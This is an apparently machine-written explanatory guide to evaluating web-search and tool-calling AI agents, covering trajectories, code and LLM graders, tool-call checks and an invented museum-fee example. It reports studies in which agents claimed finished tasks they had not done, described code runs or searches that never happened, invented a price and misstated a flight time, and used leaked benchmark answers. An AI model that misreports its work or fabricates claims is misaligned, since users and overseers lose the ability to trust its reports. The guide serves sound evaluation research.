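# Evaluating AI agents that search the web or call tools: checks on tool use, answer length and answer content

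## How a search agent works and how its runs are graded

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task by using tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, adds that the agent runs in a loop, making one decision after another, and decides for itself how to do the task. A search agent is an agent whose main tool is web search. It suits questions whose answers change or lie outside the model's training data, such as a train fare, a football score or the current head of a company.

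To evaluate a search agent, testers give it tasks, record what it does, and score either the answer alone or both the answer and the steps that led to it. The steps matter because an agent can give a right answer without looking anything up.

### The loop

A language model can only produce output; it cannot run a search. When a search is needed, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function, such as web_search, and supplies its arguments, such as a query. A separate program, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, carries out the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for Claude, the company's family of models. In outline:

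1. The harness sends the model the user's question and a list of the available tools, with the arguments that each one takes.
2. The model outputs one or more tool calls.
3. The harness runs them and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model, which outputs either more tool calls or ordinary text.
5. Text without a tool call normally ends the loop, and the user receives it as the final answer.

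The loop can also end early if the model reaches its output limit or refuses to continue. For web search, Anthropic runs steps 2 to 4 on its own servers, so a single request may trigger several searches before a response comes back. If this inner loop reaches its maximum number of rounds, the server returns an unfinished turn marked "paused", and the tester's program has to send the conversation back for the work to continue. A tester who missed the marker would grade an incomplete run.

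A search agent's model decides how many searches to make. *Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on search engines built for agents, describes the usual pattern, in which the model writes out what information is still missing, issues a query, reads the passages that come back, and repeats this until it judges that it has enough. The model also decides whether to search at all. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current prices or recent events and answers directly when it depends on settled facts or mathematics. OpenAI also lets the model choose in its main programming interface, though an older interface always searches first. OpenAI's *Web search* warns developers that if they leave the tool out of the agent's configuration, asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on. So when the record of a run contains no search, the model may have chosen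 not to search, or the tester may have forgotten to supply the tool.

Runs vary widely in length. Anthropic gives a figure of one to three searches for a question about a single fact, and ten or more for a comparison of several things. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 harder tasks that require reading and comparing several pages, using the same harness and five web tools for every model. The models averaged between 9.5 and 22 searches per task. More searching did not necessarily lead to better answers, as GPT-6.1-Sol searched least and had the highest answer score.

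A test of an agent always tests its model and harness together, and both matter. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the Tongyi DeepResearch agent's harness and swapped the model inside it. They drew each run as a graph with a node for every query. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, the median graph had 67 nodes with the agent's own model, 21 with GPT-5 and 6 with Qwen3-32B.

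### Trajectory, final answer and outcome

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its trajectory is the full record of the messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Other writers call this a "transcript" or "trace". OpenAI's *Trace grading*, for instance, defines a trace as the end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps.

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample log for a question about the birth of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. It is about as short as the log of a search run can be:

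| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text | The model announces a search for Shannon's date of birth |
| 2 | Tool call | web_search, with the query "claude shannon birth date" |
| 3 | Tool result | One page: the title and address of Shannon's Wikipedia article, with its text in encrypted form |
| 4 | Final answer | "Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan", with a citation of the article |

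Even in this example, the log does not confirm everything in the answer. The citation's short excerpt from the article gives Shannon's dates of birth and death but not the town. The article may name Petoskey further down, but a tester cannot confirm that from the log, because Anthropic encrypts the text of search results and only its own servers can decrypt it for the model. What a trajectory contains therefore depends partly on the provider and the settings. One option in Anthropic's search tool omits certain raw results from the response, and OpenAI's tool has a separate field listing every URL consulted, often more than the answer cites.

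Liu and colleagues give the idea a formal definition. Write *h* for the reasoning text that the model outputs in a round, *a* for its action (a tool and the arguments), and *o* for the observation, meaning whatever the tool returned. A run of *n* rounds with final answer *F* then has the trajectory

τ = ((h₁, a₁, o₁), (h₂, a₂, o₂), …, (hₙ, aₙ, oₙ), F).

The number *n* is the round in which the harness registers that the model is finished, or the maximum budget if that comes first. Liu and colleagues set the budget at 120. For grading, it matters that failed searches stay in the record as observations, in the order they happened. It also matters that *h* covers only text the model wrote out, because this makes a trajectory much weaker evidence of why an agent acted than of what it did.

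An excerpt from one of their runs shows how small the steps can be. Qwen3.7-Plus was looking for a conference venue in central London for 80 to 120 people. In round 11 it ran a search, and the results included BMA House. In round 12 it opened that page, but the tool returned only details such as the title and the length (10,376 characters). In round 13 the model read the first 3,000 characters. In round 14 it searched the page for the word "delegate" and got four matches, with room capacities in the surrounding text. A tester who counted the page as read after round 12 would have been wrong, because the model had not yet seen any of its text.

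The final answer is the text the agent gives the user at the end of a run. It is easy to confuse with the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering article from January 2026, illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The agent's final answer may be a message that it has booked the flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, which a tester checks by querying it.

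An agent that only looks things up changes nothing in its environment, so a tester has no result, such as a reservation, to check afterwards. The trajectory is the only evidence of how the agent reached its answer.

### Code, models and people as graders

A check is a yes-or-no test on a trajectory, a final answer or an outcome, such as whether the trajectory contains a call to web_search. A grader applies one or more checks and gives a score. Anthropic's article distinguishes between code, language-model and human graders.

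Code can grade a run by comparing strings, counting words, checking which tools the agent called and with which arguments, or querying a database. It is fast and cheap, and it gives the same result every time, but it rejects good work in a form that the code's writer did not foresee. When Claude Opus 4.5 first took CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers, it scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. With the faults repaired and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Not all of that gain came from the grader, but the score more than doubled without any change to the model, so it reflected the test as much as the agent.

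An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, handles free wording better than code does. The tester writes a rubric, a list of criteria for each score, and the judge applies it to the text. This costs more than code, and the same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Anthropic recommends letting the judge give a reply such as "Unknown" when it has too little information, and comparing its verdicts with those of human experts.

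Liu and colleagues made such a comparison, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. For each item in an agent's answer, the judge decided whether the cited web pages supported it. A human reviewer labelled 946 of these items without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 94.5%. A second reviewer labelled 172 of the same items and agreed with the first on 93%. On this material, the judge differed from a person about as often as two people differed from each other. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because the reviewers kept the automatic division of each answer into items, so mistakes in that division did not count against it.

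Human graders remain the standard for checking the code and the judge. They are slow and expensive, so testers mostly use them on samples to find out whether the code or the judge can be trusted with the rest. Human graders do not always agree either, as the 93% figure shows.

Most tests of agents mix these methods. Anthropic outlines one for a customer-service agent handling a refund. Code checks the outcome by querying the records to see whether the refund went through. Code also searches the trajectory for the required calls, including one that verifies the customer's identity and one that pays out no more than $100. An LLM judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly.

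Grading a run requires a record of it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep complete logs of both the agent's work and the judge's. Its guide is mainly for simpler tests without tools, but the advice matters more for agents, because one missing tool result can make an answer impossible to assess.

### An example: the Harbour Museum

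Checks are easiest to compare when they face the same runs. The following task, test and runs are invented for that purpose.

The task is: "Look up the Harbour Museum's adult entry fee and the date it took effect." The agent has three tools: web_search takes a query and returns the titles and addresses of pages, fetch_page takes an address and returns the text of that page, and calculator takes an arithmetic expression and returns the result. According to the museum's own page, adult entry has cost €14 since 1 March 2026.

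A tester writes a first version of the test in code. A run passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- the trajectory contains a call to web_search;
- the final answer has at least eight words;
- the final answer contains the strings "€14" and "1 March 2026", character for character.

The agent then attempts the task seven times. Repeating a task is normal practice because a model can behave differently on each attempt.

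| Run | Tool calls | Final answer | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | web_search for the museum's entry fee, then fetch_page on the museum's page | "Adult entry costs €14 since 1 March 2026", with the page's address | Yes |
| B | None | Same as A | No |
| C | Same as A | "Adult entry has cost €12 since the spring of 2023" | No |
| D | web_search with the query "7 + 7", nothing else | Same as A | No |
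| E | Same as A | "€14, since 1 March 2026" | Yes |
| F | Same as A | "Adult entry is no longer €14 as of 1 March 2026; it is now €12" | No |
| G | fetch_page on the museum's page, without a search | Same as A | Yes |

The last column shows a human judgement, made before any check has run, of whether the answer gives the right fee and date and the agent looked both up during the run.

Runs A, E and G meet both. E's answer is short, but it gives the two facts the user asked for. In G, the model supplied the museum's web address itself and opened the page without using a search engine. This still counts because the task requires looking something up, and reading the museum's own page does that.

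Runs C and F fail because of their answers. In both, the agent had the correct page but reported something that didn't match it. The agent's answer in F gives the right price and date but says the price no longer holds.

B and D should both fail because the task was to look the fee up, and neither agent did. The agent in B consulted nothing, and the agent in D searched for "7 + 7", which has no bearing on a museum's prices. Their answers must have come from the model's training data or a lucky guess, and each ends with the address of a page that the agent never opened. These two grades are more open to dispute, because both answers are correct and would serve a visitor who only wants to know how much money to bring.

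Because these verdicts are fixed in advance, the test can be graded too. Accepting a run that should fail is a false pass, and rejecting one that should pass is a false fail.

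## Why a correct final answer is not enough

The agent gave the same final answer in runs A, B and D of the Harbour Museum task, but only run A should pass. A grader that reads only the final answer cannot tell the three apart. A stricter rubric or a better judge would not help, because the runs differ in what the agent did before it answered.

### The argument and its premises

The case against grading the answer alone runs as follows:

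1. The purpose of the test is to show that the agent can do the task by an acceptable route.
2. Several routes lead to the same answer.
3. Some of those routes are unacceptable, or will not work next time.
4. Therefore a correct answer alone does not show that the agent can do the task by an acceptable route.

Different routes led to the same answer in the museum runs, but not all of them will keep working. If the museum raises its fee to €15, an agent that repeats run A will find the new price on the page, but one that repeats B or D will probably keep answering €14 until someone trains the model on newer data. B and D also mislead today's readers, who will take the cited address as a sign that the agent opened the page.

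The premise about the test's purpose is the easiest to dispute, since all three answers would serve the museum's visitor equally well. Testers usually care how the agent reached its answer, because they want to predict how it will handle new questions, and a lucky guess is little help with that. But someone who needs only one answer and can confirm it independently can reject the premise, and the argument fails for that use.

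The argument against grading only the final answer is older than search agents. *GroundEval* (2026), a paper on grading agents with code, traces it to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which showed that feedback on the final answer alone can reward wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *TRACE* (2026) applies the argument to agents doing long research tasks, where an accuracy score gives full credit for a correct answer even if the agent relied on evidence it had made up.

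*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how misleading an answer-only grader can be. It used a simulated customer-support desk, with 100 correct runs and 300 runs that each contained one deliberate fault. In 200 of the faulty runs, the fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. For example, the agent refunded an order but skipped the required eligibility check. An LLM judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs just as often, so it was objecting to normal replies rather than detecting faults. The same model, when shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

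A judge that could see the steps still often missed errors in the answer. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply. The step-checking judge caught one wording, a voucher offered as an apology, all 8 times it appeared, but it caught the other three wordings only once in 42 runs. Testers therefore need one check for the steps and another for the answer.

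### Answers from memory, luck and leaked tests

A satisfactory final answer can hide at least four problems. The agent may have answered from memory or by luck, broken the rules along the way, claimed work it never did, or found the answer in leaked test material.

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) describe agents that relied on memory or shortcuts. They tested research agents built on three OpenAI models with 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 5 new questions of their own. For each question they wrote a checklist about the process, with 133 yes-or-no items in all, and an LLM judge filled it in from the full trajectory. For example, agents did sums without the calculator, took an answer from a paper's abstract without opening the paper, and recalled facts that they should have looked up.

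One of the new questions asked how many points the drivers over 28 had scored at a Formula 1 race. With GPT-4.1, the agent gave the right answer, 46, and followed every step on the checklist except using code to add up the points. With GPT-4.1-mini, the agent scored higher for following the process (97 out of 100, against 84 with GPT-4.1) but gave a wrong answer. With o3-mini, the agent never looked at the race calendar, named the wrong race, and described running code that it had not run.

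Accuracy also did not track process scores on the GAIA questions. The agent with o3-mini got 6 of the 15 right with an average process score of 44, while the one with GPT-4.1-mini got 5 right with an average of 70. A one-question difference means little in such a small study, but the gap in process scores is much larger, and a tester who looked only at accuracy would miss it.

Gritta and colleagues wrote new questions because some agents could find GAIA answers, or parts of them, online instead of doing the research. BrowseComp has a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, updated in March 2026, the model reached 11 BrowseComp answers in unintended ways, but it still got 8 of those 11 problems right without the leaks.

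An agent may find a leaked answer by searching and report it accurately. Checking that the agent used the search tool would miss the leak, so the tester has to look at which pages it opened. Leaks can also come from the people who build the agent. In December 2025 the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, removed one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples contained items from the test.

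### Correct results by a forbidden procedure

Some tests avoid the weaknesses of the final answer by checking the outcome instead. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known example. The agent works for a simulated shop or airline, has a written policy to follow, and talks to a customer played by another language model. When the conversation ends, code compares the company's database with a target state specified by the test's designers. The original release has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

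Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, call this method final-state evaluation. It accepts any trajectory that leads to the target state, so an agent does not lose points for making its calls in an unforeseen order, but it does not check how the agent got there. τ-bench can also check the agent's actions and messages, but Keren and colleagues note that these checks do not count toward the main score for most tasks.

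Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined what the database comparison lets through. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. An LLM judge, GPT-5 again, then read the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript, and decided whether each run met six conditions:

- the agent's actions followed the policy;
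- its statements about the policy were accurate;
- its claims about its own actions matched its tool calls;
- it reported data as the tools had returned them;
- it respected the customer's stated wishes;
- it answered the customer's questions or explained why it could not.

Write *U* for the benchmark's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and *I*₁ to *I*₆ for the six conditions, each also 1 or 0. The stricter verdict is the product

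*U*′ = *U* × *I*₁ × *I*₂ × *I*₃ × *I*₄ × *I*₅ × *I*₆,

so one violation is enough to turn a pass into a fail. Cao and colleagues call a run with *U* = 1 and *U*′ = 0 a corrupt success. Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain.

| Model and domain | Runs passed | Passed under the stricter verdict | Tasks passed four times out of four | Same, under the stricter verdict |
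|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

The stricter scoring also changes the ranking. In retail, Mistral ranks above Kimi by the benchmark's own count but below it under the six conditions. Four-out-of-four reliability falls especially steeply, because one violation in any of the four runs means the agent fails the task.

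Some of the violations would have done real harm. A Mistral agent told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, a figure it had made up, then charged $209 after the customer agreed. The run passed because the database held the right ticket. A Kimi agent booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 pm, although the tool had returned 11 pm. In a GPT-5 run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent had looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but it passed the case to a human with a note calling the customer a Gold member.

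All of these percentages depend on the judge's labels, so Cao and colleagues checked them. For actions flagged as unnecessary or forbidden, they compared the agent's calls with the expected ones and confirmed 215 of 238 flags. For other kinds of error, they confirmed 134 of 150 by hand. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed 124. Leaving out the seven mistakes lowers the corrupt share of airline successes only slightly, from 27% to 25% for GPT-5 and from 78% to about 74% for Mistral.

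The hand-reading covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it could not show how many violations the judge had missed, and the true shares may be higher. The comparison between models is less secure than the overall finding because GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as its competitors'. If it was more lenient towards its own, reading the flagged runs would not have revealed that.

The results also depend on how strict the rules are. Charging a customer three times the agreed price disqualifies a run, but so does leaving out the exception for cabin upgrades when saying that a basic-economy ticket cannot be modified. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. Still, *MANTRA* (2026) reports similar results with a different method. Six models attempted 285 tasks five times each, under formal rules about which calls an agent must make and when. None of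 the models reached very high compliance, and 76% of the failed checks were due to a missing call.

Reading the runs by hand also revealed faults in τ-bench itself. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a ticket that the policy does not let the agent cancel or change. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message contained the signal that ends the conversation, so the agent could not make the booking. The run passed because the database had not changed. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, even though the task's written criteria only rule out cancelling or changing the original ticket.

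Four of Mistral's apparent failures to act also involved this end signal, so the count of broken promises somewhat overstates how much the agents were at fault. Keren and colleagues note that other researchers have found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench. A corrected version now exists.

### Claims of work that the agent did not do

Cao and colleagues looked for faults in runs that the benchmark had accepted. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined how often agents in failed runs told the user that the task was done. Advani calls this false success.

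Advani mainly studied 9,876 trajectories from eight model families on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds telecom tasks. Of these, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. A failed run was labeled a false success if the message contained a claim of success but no admission of failure, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither. In a sample of 200 runs, leaving out the ambiguous ones, a human reader agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

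False successes made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. There were 616 in total, about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The telecom figure might be low because the customer in those tasks can also use tools, and so can notice that nothing has changed. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because only one domain works this way and it contains just 15 cases.

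Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate email, payment and shopping apps. Some of these agents record in a database whether they think they succeeded, so the labels do not depend on phrases. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agents had marked 1,425 (76%) as successes. This figure does not describe AppWorld as a whole, because Advani left out runs without a record and two of the four agent designs, which never recorded a failure.

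The τ²-bench labels also need some caution, because they mark failed runs in which the agent claimed to have finished something, and that claim can still be true. An agent that moved a booking to the wrong flight could truthfully say that it had changed the booking. Where the benchmark's target is wrong, as with the $186 booking, an agent that did good work and said so would count as a false success.

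Advani then tested whether LLM judges could pick out the false successes, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Five judge models, each with five different prompts, scored between 0.46 and 0.64 on τ²-bench. Giving three of them the full task specification did not raise the best score. On AppWorld, judges had to tell false successes from admitted failures using a list of the agent's calls, and the best score was 0.54.

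The judges seem to have taken a confident tone as evidence of success. They rated runs that ended with a claim of success as much more likely to be complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever had happened in the run. Removing the last message helped some judges, but only a little.

Advani got better results with much simpler programs, text classifiers trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs. On τ²-bench, they scored about 0.83 for tasks that were not in their training data. On AppWorld, classifiers that used sequences of calls instead of words scored up to 0.95. If a reviewer could check only 10% of the τ²-bench runs, the classifier's selection would contain 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's. About half of the classifier's selection would be false alarms.

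The classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labelled examples of similar tasks and the judges were not. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored below 0.70. Classifiers detect patterns that tend to accompany false claims, without checking whether any claim is true. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer judges may do better.

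Advani's judges did far worse than Mohammadi's step-checking judge, probably partly because their material was harder. Mohammadi tested the judge on scripted runs that were perfect except for one inserted fault. The step-checking prompt flagged only 6 of 13 flawed runs by a real agent. In the other 7, the agent had stopped early and sent a reply that read as if the problem were solved, which is very close to what Advani calls false success.

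The two studies describe faults that a tester would find in different places. A false success on τ²-bench fails the database check, so a tester who runs that check will catch it even if every judge misses it. A corrupt success passes the database check, so the tester can find it only by examining the trajectory. The trajectory is also the only place to verify a search agent's claim that it read five sources.

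### When the result is enough

Checking how an agent reached its result takes time and money, and is sometimes not worth it. If only the result matters and a tester can verify it directly, as with a reservation in a database, the tester can quickly query the database and accept the result however the agent reached it. To grade the process on the Formula 1 question, a person had to write a checklist and an LLM judge had to read a long trajectory, because GPT-4.1 accumulated more than 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on that task. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a grader limited to one model call per run to reduce this expense.

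Route checks can also reject good work. GPT-4.1 lost points for adding up a few numbers without code, although its total was right. Whether that deserves a penalty depends on the application, and testers probably should not forbid a step unless they can say what harm it would do. Checking the trajectory also cannot always replace checking the result. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) describes a method that grades from the trajectory alone, and lists as a limitation that the method cannot confirm a database change that the trajectory does not show.

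Some benchmarks fail to check the result itself. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark with a tool that reports every change to the records as done, although by design it changes nothing. The grader accepts the tool's message, so the score measures only whether the agent sent the right request.

Established benchmarks make many other grading mistakes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tests of tool use and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%. The errors included both false passes and false fails, and their causes included overly strict database comparisons, wrong answer keys, and LLM judges that gave credit for unfinished work. Testers therefore have to weigh the errors of a route check against those of the result check they would otherwise rely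 on.

For web search, a correct final answer is enough only under narrower conditions. The user must want only the fact, the tester must have a correct, current answer to check against, and the agent must have been very unlikely to give that answer without researching it.

A small calculation shows why that last condition matters. Suppose that an agent does the research in a share *s* of its runs and is then right with probability *p*, and that in its other runs it is right with probability *q*. The share of its right answers that come from research is

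*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*).

With *s* = 0.5, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, only 60% of right answers come from the agent's research. If *q* is only 0.02, the share rises to 98%, and a right answer is good evidence that the agent did the research.

A tester can lower *q* by asking about things that changed after the model's training data ends, and by asking for an exact name or figure instead of a yes or no. If the Harbour Museum had changed its fee the day before the test, run B would have been very unlikely. A leak raises *q* again because it gives the agent another way to answer correctly without doing the research.

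A careful tester can meet these conditions, but they rarely hold in ordinary use. People ask a search agent a question because they do not know the answer, so they have to repeat the search or read the agent's search record to verify its response.

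## Checking that the right tool was called

The first version of the Harbour Museum test requires a call to web_search somewhere in the trajectory. This condition wrongly accepts run D, where the agent searched only for "7 + 7", and wrongly rejects run G, where the agent opened the museum's own page without searching. A tester can't reject D without checking the search query, or accept G without allowing a second tool.

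### Six conditions on a tool call

The Python code below applies six conditions to a run. Each call *c* has a name, arguments and a result.

```python
LOOKUP = {"web_search"}
BANNED = {"calculator"}

looked_up = any(
    c.name in LOOKUP           # presence: the agent called the tool
    and valid(c.arguments)     # validity: the arguments have the right form
    and suits(c.arguments)     # relevance: they fit the question
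    and succeeded(c.result)    # success: the tool returned something usable
    for c in run.calls
)
within_limit = sum(c.name in LOOKUP for c in run.calls) <= 3
no_banned_tool = not any(c.name in BANNED for c in run.calls)
```

The test checks presence, validity, relevance and success inside one `any(...)`, which is true only if at least one call meets all four conditions. If the tester checked each condition separately, an agent could pass by making a relevant search that failed and an irrelevant one that worked.

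For the museum task, suppose `valid` accepts any non-empty query or well-formed web address, and `suits` checks for both "harbour" and "museum" in the arguments. The address of the museum's page, harbourmuseum.example, contains both words. The table adds the four look-up conditions one at a time, then shows the call limit and the ban separately. The last column shows run G after the tester adds fetch_page to `LOOKUP`.

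| Condition | A | B | D | G | G, with fetch_page allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| … and validity | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| … and relevance | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| … and success | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| At most three look-ups | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No call to the calculator | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
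| Correct verdict | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Allowing fetch_page corrects the result for run G and doesn't change the results for the other three runs. It cannot correct the result for D, because a longer list of tools only makes the presence condition easier to meet. The relevance condition rejects D. Run B passes the call limit and the ban because an agent that calls no tools cannot break either, so these two conditions are useful only alongside a look-up condition.

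**Validity.** Code can check most of what makes arguments valid. Developers describe each tool to the model in a schema that lists the tool's arguments and their types. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, points out that a harness can use this schema to validate arguments before a call runs. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, a guide to the graders in its Foundry service, lists six criteria for arguments. Four concern form: the types must be right, the format must be right, every required argument must be present, and there must be no unexpected ones. The query "7 + 7" meets all four. The other two criteria, that the values are based on the conversation and that they are appropriate, require an LLM judge. The whole run fails if any argument is wrong.

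The keyword rule in `suits` is a crude test of relevance. It would wrongly accept a search for the Harbour Museum's architect and reject a sensible query in another language. An LLM judge given the question and the query handles both cases better, but makes errors of its own.

Microsoft also has a grader for whether tool calls succeeded, which looks for technical errors such as time-outs. But a search can finish without an error and still return nothing useful. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) examined agents whose search tool refused their requests. After four refusals in a row and no other results, one agent, Search-R1, wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." This is true in *Hamlet*, but no search had returned it. The paper reports that Search-R1 routinely described retrievals that never happened. If a refusal arrives as ordinary text, a check for error codes will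 count all four calls as successes.

**Call limit.** Agents often repeat searches that have already failed, and asking them to stop does little. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search agents that can hand work to other agents, tested Qwen and GPT-5 with an instruction not to repeat searches. The share of consecutive queries that were effectively the same hardly changed. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents with a source that kept failing. Where the agents' judgements were recorded, they called the source's results useless 97–100% of the time, yet most rarely stopped on that judgement. A stopping rule in the prompt worked at most partly. When the harness forced an answer after five useless results in a row, success on the failing source rose for every model. A tester who wants to prevent wasted searches should therefore put the limit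 in the harness, because a check can only report them afterwards.

**Ban.** Apple's *ToolCallEvaluator*, a grader for developers building on iOS 27 and the company's other systems, checks for calls to disallowed tools. A ban makes sense when the call itself does harm, for example by sending an email the user hasn't approved. None of the museum agent's tools can do such harm, and the calculator is on the disallowed list only to complete the example.

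### The checks in any-agent and Microsoft's Agent Framework

*Your First Agent Evaluation*, a tutorial for Mozilla.ai's any-agent library for building and testing agents, demonstrates a presence check. The tutorial's agent has two tools, search_web and visit_webpage, and has to name the winner of the 2024 Goya Award for best film and give details such as its audience score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The library records the run as a list of steps called spans. A function named check_tool_usage returns true if any span that records a tool execution has the required tool's name.

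A run passes check_tool_usage if it includes a call to search_web, uses fewer than 20,000 tokens and at most ten steps, and produces more than 50 characters of output. The code also records whether the agent opened a page, but this doesn't affect the result. So an agent that read only the list of search results could pass, and one that went straight to the right page without searching would fail. Among the museum runs, A and D pass and B and G fail, as they did under the presence condition.

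According to the tutorial, code of this kind can detect whether the agent used a tool but not whether it understood the result. In the tutorial's last example, an LLM judge is given the trajectory and its own search tool. The judge must check that the agent visited Rotten Tomatoes and looked at the audience score instead of the critics' score. A list of tool names can't express this condition because it concerns which information on the page is relevant.

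Microsoft's Agent Framework, another library for building agents, has three ready-made tool checks, which Microsoft's *Evaluation* documents:

- tool_called_check requires calls to the tools that the tester names;
- tool_calls_present requires every call that the tester has listed for the question, in any order, and allows extra calls;
- tool_call_args_match also compares the arguments.

*Microsoft Agent Framework (Python)*, an independent guide to the library, explains that the tester can set tool_called_check to require all of the named tools or any one of them. If the named tools are web_search and fetch_page, "any" accepts A, D and G, while "all" accepts only A. "All" correctly rejects D, but only because that agent happened not to open a page. An agent that searched for "7 + 7" and then opened a random page would pass.

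The tool_call_args_match check requires each expected argument to have the expected value and ignores any additional arguments. This works for a city or a date but works badly for searches. If the expected query is "Harbour Museum entry fee", for example, the check rejects "Harbour Museum ticket price". According to the guide, tool_calls_present passes any question for which the tester has listed no calls. It therefore cannot catch an agent that searched unnecessarily.

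Microsoft's page shows developers how to write a custom check with an example that is weaker than any of these. The check, used_search, returns true if any message in the conversation contains the word "search". An agent would pass if it wrote "I did not need to search for this", or if it did nothing and the user's request contained the word.

### Scores for tasks that need several tools

When a task needs several tools, a tester may want to know how many of them the agent used. Let *E* be the set of tools that the task requires and *U* the set that the agent called. Then

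tool-selection accuracy = |*E* ∩ *U*| / |*E*|,

where the bars mean "the number of tools in". Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*, use this measure for agents that solve chemistry problems. A matching score for arguments is

argument accuracy = (arguments with a correct value) / (all arguments that the tester compared).

Suppose the museum task also asks for the total price for 12 adults, so it requires web_search, fetch_page and calculator. The agent runs a sensible search, opens an outdated page with the 2023 prices, and multiplies without the calculator. It used two of the three tools, so its tool-selection accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. Each of its two calls had one argument, and only the search query was right, so its argument accuracy is 1/2, or 50%. A tester who counted the missing calculator call as a wrong argument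 would get 1/3 instead, so published scores are hard to compare without their denominators.

An agent that called every available tool would have a tool-selection accuracy of 100%. To detect unnecessary tool use, a tester can compute |*E* ∩ *U*| / |*U*|, the share of called tools that the task required. Microsoft's Tool Selection grader fails a run that uses unnecessary tools, and an older version of its tool-call grader, which used a scale from 1 to 5, counted both missing and excessive calls.

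Neither score measures repeated calls to the same tool, so Liu, Jia and colleagues also counted rounds of tool use, on tasks that required between two and seven. Gemini 2.5 Flash used about the same number whatever the task required, averaging 5.7 rounds on the two-round tasks and 6.4 on the seven-round tasks. GPT-5.5 was close to the required number on the two-round tasks, with 1.9, but stopped early on the seven-round tasks, with 5.5.

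### Deciding whether to search at all

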